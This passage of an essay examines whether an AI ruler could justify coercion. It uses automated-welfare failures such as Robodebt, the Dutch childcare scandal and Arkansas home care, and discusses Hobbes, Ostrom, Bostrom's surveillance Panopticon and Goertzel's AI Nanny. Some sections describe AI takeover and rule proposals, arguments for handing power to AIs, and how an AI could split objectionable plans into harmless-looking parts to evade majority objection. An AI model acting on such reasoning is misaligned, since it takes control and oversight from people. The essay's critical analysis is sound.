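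Whether the burden is fair depends on who loses what and, as with any other division, on which welfare formula is chosen. Taking 20 per cent from everybody leaves a patient with 152 litres of water and a neighbour with 72. The patient may have to shorten her dialysis, which is a more serious loss than the neighbour's shorter shower.

The claim that the hardship is temporary needs an end date and a reason to think people will recover. The administrator can reopen the valves when it rains, but that won't repair a heart damaged by missed dialysis. Having the cut lapse automatically also helps, because otherwise the council may find another use for the water.

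Some cuts would pass all four tests. If the town needs the reserve for fires, has already mended its pipes, exempts the patients and restores full rations with the first rain, the other residents have little reason to complain.

In Australia and the Netherlands, governments that used automated systems to save money mostly avoided this argument by saying they were recovering money from people who had no right to it. If that had been true, nobody would have lost anything they were owed, so their defence depended on whether the systems identified the right people.

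### Robodebt in Australia

In May 2015 the Australian government adopted a budget package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums in this case are in Australian dollars). Most of the savings were to come from recovering benefits paid to people who had misreported their earnings. The resulting scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, describes how it worked:

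1. The department obtained a person's income from the tax office.
2. It divided this income evenly over the fortnights in a period.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.
4. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain why.
5. If the person didn't explain the difference, it declared a debt.
6. It collected the debt from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

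This was a fixed rule, and no part of it learned from data. Its main flaw was in the second step, called income averaging. Take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, which drops by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. Her income for the year is $19,500, or an average of $750 a fortnight. Someone who really earned that much every fortnight would be entitled to

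500 − 0.5 × (750 − 100) = $175.

The rule therefore counts $325 of each payment as an overpayment and produces a debt of 13 × $325 = $4,225. Mia owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that it suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The law also required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally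 misleading another department's staff while they prepared the proposal. The commission made a corruption finding against one other person and cleared four more, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. When officials recalculated the debts from real earnings, some people turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken. But the averaging had not established this, because it also produced debts for people like Mia.

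People who appealed found the error early. A tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. In November 2019, the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful after she challenged it in the Federal Court. It stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it decided to cancel the debts it had calculated this way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

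The court approved a first settlement of about $112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation. People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can take $1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment that might give them much more. Relatives and others close to someone who died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result. The last payments are due by July 2028.

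Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company that helped finance the case had gone to the appeals court over the $35 million Justice Beach awarded it. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government plans to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

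SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. That cost is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government never collected. Even excluding that $1 billion, the scheme failed to save money, because the government repaid what it had collected and must pay up to $660.5 million more under the settlements.

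### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher controls in response to news that gangs had fraudulently claimed Dutch benefits in the names of people from Bulgaria. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. This gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the parents had done anything wrong.

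The Dutch tax authority used a model to decide which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials examined those with the highest scores, but did not know why those applications had scored high. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, including in this model.

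A fixed rule, which people had made, determined how much a parent had to repay. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share of the costs, officials often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €11,000 and she has to pay €1,000, but she has receipts for only €800. She has shown that €11,800 of the costs were paid, so a proportional rule would leave her

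11,000 × 11,800 / 12,000 ≈ €10,817

and reclaim about €183. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed all €11,000.

Officials, not the model, selected some of the victims. A separate team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers before finding out what each parent had done. In 2014 it did this to families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of them, fought the decisions for years, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the authority had treated the parents unfairly. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest.

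The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed proportional repayment. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

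At that time the usual estimate was 26,000 affected parents, many with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and those with larger losses can claim more. Redress will cost several billion euros, far more than the fraud controls could have saved.

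### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas is a less clear case of austerity, because the state did not present its new system as a way to save money. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, federal officials approved a new version of the state's programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours of care. The department's *Financial Impact Statement* predicted that the new rules would raise spending by $25.1 million in the first full year. Most of the state's share of the increase came from a higher hourly rate for the organisations that provide care. Officials may still have hoped that the tool would hold down the number of hours, but they gave consistency as their reason for using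 it.

From January 2016 the system worked as follows:

1. A nurse asked the person a standard set of questions, for example about whether they needed help eating.
2. An algorithm used the answers to place the person in a tier.
3. Each tier came with a fixed number of hours a week.
4. The nurse could not change the result.

Researchers had worked out the tiers from data on how much care different patients receive, but the software applied fixed rules and did not learn. Previously, nurses had used their own judgement and commonly gave people up to 56 hours a week. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32, a cut of 43 per cent. The people who sued the state alleged the same average cut, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

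About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme lost hours of care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued. They describe people who, with too little help, lay in their own waste, got bedsores and missed medical appointments. The lawyers had an interest in presenting the cuts as severe, but the state's supreme court also accepted that the cuts caused harm that money could not repair, according to Midpage's (2017) summary of the ruling.

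The lawsuits also revealed plain mistakes in the algorithm. The Markup (2020) reports that the company that installed it did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy, so hundreds of people got too few hours. Without a lawsuit, people had little chance to challenge the algorithm's decisions.

In May 2018 a judge barred Arkansas from using the system because the state had not told the public clearly enough what it was changing. His ruling did not settle whether the algorithm was fair. About a week later he held the department in contempt for defying his order, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Arkansas could not return to the old method. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal official wrote that the state could not let nurses allocate hours at their discretion, which she considered too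 subjective.

The lawyers' account of those years, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says that 30 per cent of people on the programme were found ineligible for any care under the replacement, which started in 2019. Three of them lost their care while they were still appealing. The state settled their case for $460,000 in 2023 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). Each received $120,000, and the rest went on legal costs. Anyone who appeals in time now keeps their care during the appeal unless they opt out.

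### Proof, appeals and harm that nobody measured

In all three cases, officials and ministers chose the aims, approved the rules and decided whether to continue, so none of these systems was an AI ruler. The software handled administration, and in the Netherlands the model only flagged people for officials to check. But an AI ruler would probably collect information, handle appeals and measure success in similar ways, and the cases show how those tasks can go wrong.

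Normally, a government that says someone owes it money has to prove it. Robodebt shifted that burden by making people explain discrepancies, sometimes years after the work in question, and it treated silence much like an admission of debt. Suppose a department writes to 1,000 people whose records don't match, and 300 of them really owe money. If 400 people don't reply, and people who owe money are no more likely to stay silent than anyone else, then 280 of the 400 resulting debts are false. People who are ill, have moved or have lost their payslips are especially likely not to reply, and many of them need the benefit most. The Dutch rule shifted the burden even further, because a parent could lose the whole allowance over one missing receipt.

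Appeals often helped one person without correcting the rule. An Australian who won at the tribunal cleared her debt, while the department used the same calculation on thousands of others. The Royal Commission recommended a mandatory system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and an end to collecting debts while people dispute them, unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms. These changes would help with errors in a rule but would do less for someone who objects to the target itself, because an appeal body normally checks whether officials followed the law.

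The savings figures also left out most of the harm. Australian officials could count the dollars they collected, but their accounts did not show how many people skipped meals to pay. Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebts. In Arkansas, hours of care were easy to record, but they did not show when someone lay in bed all day because nobody came to lift her. This matters for the defence of austerity, because a government that doesn't measure the hardship cannot know whether cuts are the least bad option. Some of the hardship was also permanent, since compensation in 2028 cannot undo a death in 2017.

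### Do human caseworkers do better?

Defenders of automated systems reply that people also make mistakes. Two nurses may give the same patient different hours of care, one of them because she likes the patient's family. Brant Fries, a health researcher who designed the kind of system Arkansas used, rejected the argument that a system has failed if the people it affects can't understand it. He also said in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that he sympathised with the people who lost hours. He advises governments to let people keep their old level of care, or at least to adjust it gradually. In his view, part of the damage in Arkansas came from a sudden change that the algorithm did not require.

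The reply is right that automation should be compared with real officials, who are often inconsistent. But human mistakes tend to differ from one official to another. If 50 nurses assess 160 people each, a nurse who misunderstands cerebral palsy will misjudge a few patients, whereas a formula that leaves it out can misjudge every patient who has it. A formula is also easier to repair, since correcting one line of code can help everybody at once. Automation therefore has an advantage only if someone looks for the errors and has the power to correct them. In Australia, officials continued despite having the tribunal's decisions.

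In June 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* described Smart Check, a learned model that Amsterdam tested against its own caseworkers for selecting welfare applications to investigate. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced this bias in tests, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. Another model might do better, but the trial shows that a model can pass a test for bias and still treat people unequally when officials use it on new applicants, which is a good reason to run a trial before a model affects anyone's income.

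### AI in benefit decisions since 2025

Governments have continued to automate benefit decisions, and some now use more capable AI systems. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that officials in New Hampshire are working with Google's Gemini to make it easier for people claiming unemployment benefit to submit information. In 2027, Medicaid and SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent checks, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI instead of government employees. Axios also reports that people can lose benefits they are entitled to because of a small discrepancy between their applications for different programmes. Robodebt cases began with this kind of mismatch, although an agency could ask an official to investigate before stopping any payments.

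Older kinds of automation still cause trouble. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 900 jobseekers. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the software kept cancelling them without this step.

The closest recent parallel to a savings target comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some operations for knee pain. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for treatment they judge unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. In a KFF Health News article republished by Raw Story, a spokesman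 for the agency that runs Medicare promised strict oversight and said that automated tools would support clinical decisions, not replace them. A critic quoted in the article doubts that the agency knows how it will tell whether the pilot helps or harms patients.

A clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician has time to disagree with the software, and some scholars doubt that such reviews routinely happen at private insurers. The payment scheme makes this more worrying, because a company earns money from a refusal whether the treatment was useless or the patient gave up seeking it. Medicare could tell these cases apart by tracking how many of the patients it refuses later need more serious treatment.

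## Coercion justified by a shared danger

Force is easier to justify when people face a shared danger that they all want to avoid but that their own choices make worse. A ruler can then claim to be giving them a result they want but cannot reach by acting separately. The case for enforcing a savings target is weaker, because a government that misses one usually just has to borrow a little more.

### Why people who agree may still need a rule

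The drought town can use 100,000 litres a day and still have water until rain comes in 60 days. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents also has an unmetered tap that could supply an extra 50 litres a day. If one resident uses hers, she takes 3,000 litres over the 60 days, and the reservoir runs dry about 43 minutes early. If all 1,000 do, the town uses 150,000 litres a day and runs out on day 40.

Suppose the extra water is worth 5 units of welfare to the resident who takes it and does 20 units of damage, spread evenly over the town at 0.02 units each. If k of her neighbours use their taps, her own welfare changes by

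5 − 0.02(k + 1) if she uses hers, or −0.02k if she doesn't.

Using the tap leaves her 4.98 units better off whatever her neighbours do, but each resident loses 15 units if everyone uses their taps and nothing if nobody does. A reliably enforced fine worth more than 4.98 units would solve this collective-action problem, so she has good reason to vote for one, even though she would have to pay it if she broke the rule.

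Suppose a town fines residents for using extra water when its reservoir could run dry. The fine isn't paternalistic, because a resident who takes extra water is right that it benefits her. It is meant to protect residents from one another's overuse. Some would happily use less if they trusted their neighbours to do the same, and they need the fine mainly as reassurance. But the town can't tell a man with a private well that the rule gives him what he wants, because he loses nothing if the reservoir runs dry.

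### Hobbes's sovereign and Hardin's pasture

Thomas Hobbes gave an extreme version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people with no common power over them end up fighting out of competition and fear, even if they would prefer peace. Promises alone don't help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He concluded that everyone should agree to obey a sovereign, a person or assembly with undivided power to make and enforce the law. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so subjects can't dismiss it for breaking its word.

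John Locke objected that submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from other people is like escaping from polecats and foxes by moving in with lions. Hobbes expected a king to treat his subjects tolerably, because his wealth and strength come from theirs. An AI ruler with robot workers and soldiers would lack this incentive.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals and together ruin the land. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would only give an advantage to people who ignored them. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected, as with taxes and parking meters.

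Hardin's proposal is much less drastic than rule by Hobbes's sovereign, because the people who live under the rule also make it. A majority can still agree on a rule that mostly burdens others. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he wanted society to limit people's freedom to have children. He defended this with the same argument he used for parking meters, though it is a far greater intrusion.

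### Ostrom's evidence

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without a sovereign. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine meadow than he could feed over the winter. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have settled water disputes in their own weekly court for centuries.

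Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, and rules that suit local conditions and that the users can change. Monitors usually answer to the users, and penalties usually start small and rise for repeat offenders. She also reported failures, including fisheries where users never managed to enforce a limit. In laboratory games she ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups that could talk and choose their own penalties did far better than groups that had penalties but could not talk.

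These communities did use coercion, since members watched and fined one another, but Ostrom's evidence counts against the belief that coercion must come from a ruler. The drought town could put meters on the extra taps, publish the readings and let residents set the fines. An AI system might read the meters and send out the bills, making self-government cheaper to run without becoming a ruler.

Most of Ostrom's successful cases involved small, settled groups whose members could see what the others were doing. More than eight billion people share the atmosphere, and most of them will never meet. She later argued that cities, regions and countries should each act on climate change without waiting for a global authority. Whether that would be enough is much less certain than her findings about villages.

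### The Green Leviathan

In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021) asks whether people would have to give up their political freedom for AI to save the planet. According to Ritter's review, *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (2022), the book opens with an environmental militant who leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find that humanity has prevented a climate catastrophe. But humanity did so by using smart technologies to control and manipulate everyone's behaviour, which has turned the beautiful green world into a prison.

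In the essay *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) describes a society in which AI governs the Earth because people cannot cope with freedom and have delegated their decisions to it. He calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to present a dilemma. Laissez-faire preserves people's freedom from interference but does not stop climate change. Green authoritarianism might stop it, but would destroy their freedom.

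He compares the ruling AI to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). In a tale that one of the brothers tells, Christ returns to earth in Seville and the Inquisitor arrests him. The Inquisitor argues that free will is a burden most people cannot bear, and that the Church has relieved them of it by deciding for them.

The comparison with the Inquisitor fits the delegation of decisions to an AI better than it fits the danger used to justify coercion. The Inquisitor takes people's freedom because he thinks it makes them miserable, which is hard paternalism. A climate ruler can argue that one person's emissions help to flood another person's home, and even Mill would accept harm to others as a reason for force. A driver's willingness to accept the risk of climate change does not justify imposing that risk on an islander. Coeckelbergh calls the AI's rule paternalistic,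 but most of it would not be paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because it would restrict people to protect others.

Coeckelbergh argues that bans and nudges reduce different kinds of freedom. A ban on polluting cars reduces negative freedom, which is freedom from interference. A nudge, such as making the meatless meal in a canteen the easiest to choose, leaves negative freedom intact but bypasses people's reasoning, and so reduces positive freedom, which is being one's own master. He still thinks climate policy seems to need some of both, and he says European Union environmental regulation has helped.

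That concession makes the dilemma much less severe, because most existing environmental law falls between doing nothing and installing an AI ruler. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and backed the agreement with trade restrictions. Carbon emissions are harder to cut because they come from nearly everything people do, but the treaty shows that countries can sometimes coerce one another by agreement.

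Coeckelbergh's own solution is to treat freedom, following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, as capability, meaning what people are actually able to do with their lives, such as living a long life, living with others and taking part in politics. Suppose a coastal town bans private cars from its centre and spends its revenue from parking elsewhere on buses and a sea wall. A driver loses an option, but the buses let her neighbour without a car get to work, and the sea wall lets both of them go on living there. On this account, the ban may increase freedom overall. Coeckelbergh adds that those who profit most from emissions should bear more of the cost of reducing them.

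An AI ruler could also claim to increase people's capabilities while deciding everything for them. Coeckelbergh can reply that taking part in politics is itself a capability, which such a ruler would remove. This reply works best with Nussbaum's view that a just society must secure a minimum level of every central capability, so that extra safety cannot make up for having no vote. If capabilities could be traded against each other without limit, a bad enough flood would justify the Green Leviathan. Ritter raises a more practical doubt about whether strong, democratic institutions with global reach are possible.

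### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Climate change leaves time to punish polluters after the fact. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) is more concerned with technologies that might not leave time for punishment. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

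He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

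Bostrom considers a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. The police would therefore have to stop them before they acted. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

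The software in this system advises the officers rather than deciding for them, at least while they have time to disagree with it. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the software caught all 8,000 plotters but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the world's eight billion people, it would flag eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for each plotter. To meet Bostrom's ratio, it could wrongly flag at most one person in ten thousand.

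Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If true, it gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance. But he warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the reason outweighs these dangers, and he does not conclude that the world should build the Panopticon. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people buy machines to make it themselves.

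Bostrom also warns against waiting for a clear threat, because building a surveillance system would take years and the warning might come only hours or days in advance. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who gained control of the system could turn it on.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes two additions to Bostrom's plan. One is to map possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. A detailed map could also help attackers. Bostrom describes a similar problem with secrecy, since a scientist who explains why colleagues should stop publishing a dangerous idea also spreads it.

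Ćirković's other proposal is to fight totalitarianism, because he thinks it creates people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade. The novel illustrates the effect but is not evidence of how common such people are. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, 80 would get through, which would still be far too many if a single attack could end civilisation, but the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit.

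### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), considers a real AI ruler as an answer to similar dangers. It would be more intelligent than people, but not overwhelmingly so, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking technologies that threaten its work. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would be reluctant to change its own goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, which people could use the intervening time to learn to build safely.

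Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Stopping technological progress is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less able to monitor this and prevent disasters.
4. Building the Nanny is much easier than building a vastly superhuman AI that will probably have good effects.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

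He considers the first four likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement. Several critics reject the fourth. When Althaus shared the essay on the forum LessWrong in *LINK* (2011), Vladimir Nesov replied that the Nanny seemed even harder to build than the alternative. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also suggested that making the Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the same problems.

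Another LessWrong commenter, jimrandomh, explained how the safeguard of majority opposition could fail. Whether people object to a plan depends on how it is presented, and an AI could split an objectionable plan into parts that each look harmless. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

Goertzel argues that the Nanny would have no reason to turn selfish, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology. But an AI can misunderstand its goals without becoming selfish, and he admits that this problem has no perfect solution. He answers "Oops" to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch. He finds the idea odious and says he is asking people to think about it, not to build it. He defends it by comparing it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary, and challenges critics to offer a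 realistic alternative that is less bad.

### The argument from enormous stakes

The case for overriding people's rights looks even stronger if it includes everyone who might exist in the future. The argument uses expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose that giving power to an AI ruler has a one-in-ten-million chance of helping 10^16 future beings. Then the expected number of beings it helps is

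10^−7 × 10^16 = 10^9.

Beside a billion beings, almost any right of a person alive today looks small.

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, uses this kind of reasoning to answer the objection that handover would disenfranchise humans. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion (10^15) times as many digital minds as humans, and warns readers not to take the number too literally. He argues that if AIs are more likely than humans to count these minds' interests, handover would in expectation greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised.

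Another objection in the AI-written critique on Forethought's site is that he gives no probabilities. But with 10^15 digital minds per human, handover would benefit a billion of them per human even if it improved each one's chance of decent treatment by only one in a million. He also thinks the risk of humans mistreating digital minds is far from tiny, so his case doesn't require a one-in-ten-million chance. He compares handover to disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but the benefit in his example is certain.

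The most common objection is that this reasoning could justify anything. If the benefit to an expected billion people justifies overriding a vote, it also justifies sacrificing a million lives, and anyone who needs a greater benefit to justify an act can assume a larger future population. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that maximising total well-being without favouring any species could lead to recommending that AIs replace humans.

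Defenders can reply that ignoring small probabilities is also dangerous. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times has about a 63 per cent chance of disaster, which is why engineers guard against rare accidents in nuclear reactors. But engineers can study how valves and pumps fail, while nobody has comparable evidence about how an AI ruler would affect 10^16 beings.

The lack of evidence matters because a ruler could also harm those beings, for example by making a cruel system permanent. If the chance of helping them is p and the chance of harming them equally badly is q, the expected benefit is (p − q) × 10^16. If p is three in ten million and q is two in ten million, this is a gain of a billion. If the two are swapped, it is a loss of a billion, and no one can measure either probability that precisely. People already cite the size of the future on different sides of practical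 disputes. MatthewJBar, who favours faster AI development, reports that critics cite the number of potential future people as a reason to oppose it even if the risk is low.

One possible repair is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. If the probability of being able to help N beings is never more than 1/N, the expected number helped is never more than one. This would stop a fraud from winning an argument by inflating N, but it could make people dismiss a real danger because it was large.

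A utilitarian has a better reason to resist the argument when a would-be ruler makes it. Many people who want power will claim that the future depends on their having it, and most of them will be wrong. A society that accepted such claims would probably suffer repeated abuses for very little gain, so it would do better to protect rights and demand unusually strong evidence for exceptions. Someone who thinks rights matter in themselves would support the same policy, and would disagree with the utilitarian only if the evidence were very strong.

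### Tests for emergency powers

The law already has ways to permit emergency force and limit it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, lets governments suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never permits torture or slavery. Five tests would help to judge an AI ruler that claimed emergency powers:

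- *Necessity.* The danger must be serious, and ordinary powers must be unable to deal with it. If the town's residents already save enough water voluntarily, the administrator has no case for closing valves. Somebody else must make this judgement, since a ruler that declares its own emergencies can always find another one.
- *Effectiveness.* The power must actually reduce the danger. Closing household taps achieves little if a factory uses most of the water.
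- *Least restriction.* No milder measure would work about as well. The town should try publishing meter readings before it imposes fines, and it should try fines before it cuts anyone off.
- *Proportion.* The likely benefit must justify the harm. Speculative benefits to 10^16 beings could overwhelm this test, so it needs firm limits of the kind the treaty sets for torture.
- *Expiry.* The power must end on a fixed date unless people outside the ruler renew it.

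Goertzel's Nanny does worst on expiry. On LessWrong, Richard Kennaway pointed out that temporary measures tend to last, citing Britain's income tax, which was introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and has been renewed by Parliament every year since. Parliament could refuse to renew the tax, but the Nanny would keep power for up to 200 years without a vote and then pass it to another AI, not back to people. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, Goertzel suggests launching it again for another couple of centuries. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal version of the proposal, also considers a Nanny that holds back vastly superhuman AI forever.

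If the drought town's limits lapse automatically after 60 days, the timer has to be one that the administrator cannot reset.

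## Consent, secrecy and the power to withdraw

If an emergency power lapses on a fixed date, the ruler must go back to the people for their agreement to renew it. The definition of agreement matters a good deal, because on some accounts people can consent to a ration that nobody asked them about, or even one they refuse.

### Four kinds of consent

Suppose the drought town has not yet decided whether the administrator should control the valves. A resident could consent in any of four senses:

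- *Actual consent.* She says yes, freely and knowing what she is agreeing to. This licenses only what she agreed to, so a yes to limits on watering gardens does not cover cuts to drinking water.
- *Tacit consent.* She says nothing but acts in a way that counts as agreeing. John Locke thought that people consent to a government just by travelling on its roads. By that standard, anyone who turns on a tap accepts the ration.
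- *Hypothetical consent.* Nobody has asked her, but she would say yes if somebody did. A surgeon relies on this when operating on an unconscious patient. The administrator could rely on it to close the valve of a resident whose pipe bursts while she is away.
- *Idealised consent.* She would say yes if she knew more and reasoned better, whatever she says now. This could license a ration that she has refused.

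David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in 1748, arguing that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave his country, so his staying does not prove that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship asleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Turning on a tap is even weaker evidence of consent, because nobody can live without water. Tacit consent is meaningful only when people can refuse without serious hardship, as a resident could if she had her own well and chose to join the town's supply.

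The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar complaint about hypothetical consent. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, nobody can make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Hypothetical consent can still be good evidence of what someone wants when there is no time to ask. Once the resident with the burst pipe answers her phone, the administrator has to go by what she says.

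### A vote that nobody can take back

Actual consent also has limits. Suppose the town votes in spring, by 700 to 300, to give the administrator control of the valves until the reservoir refills, and the measure forbids any later vote to end the arrangement. The residents may have a sensible reason for this clause, which is that they expect to vote to open the taps on the hottest day of the year and regret it a week later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus takes a similar precaution when he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release.

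But 300 residents voted against the measure. They may have accepted majority voting as a fair procedure, but it is fair partly because the losers can try again, and this vote removes that chance. Residents who turn eighteen next year will never have voted on it. Even the 700 who voted for it had a drought of about 60 days in mind. If the rains fail for two years, the administrator will be using their consent for something they never considered. Odysseus, by contrast, knew which temptation he would face, and his crew untied him once they had passed the island.

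Mill thought nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because it is "not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". Giving up one choice for a few weeks is much less drastic, but an irrevocable vote with no end date comes closer to Mill's case the longer the drought lasts.

The town could guard against panic without binding itself permanently by requiring two votes, two weeks apart, to take back the valves. If the heat produced a panicked majority on one day in ten, and the two dates were independent, both votes would fall on panicked days only one time in a hundred. A settled majority would get the valves back after two weeks.

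### What people would want on reflection

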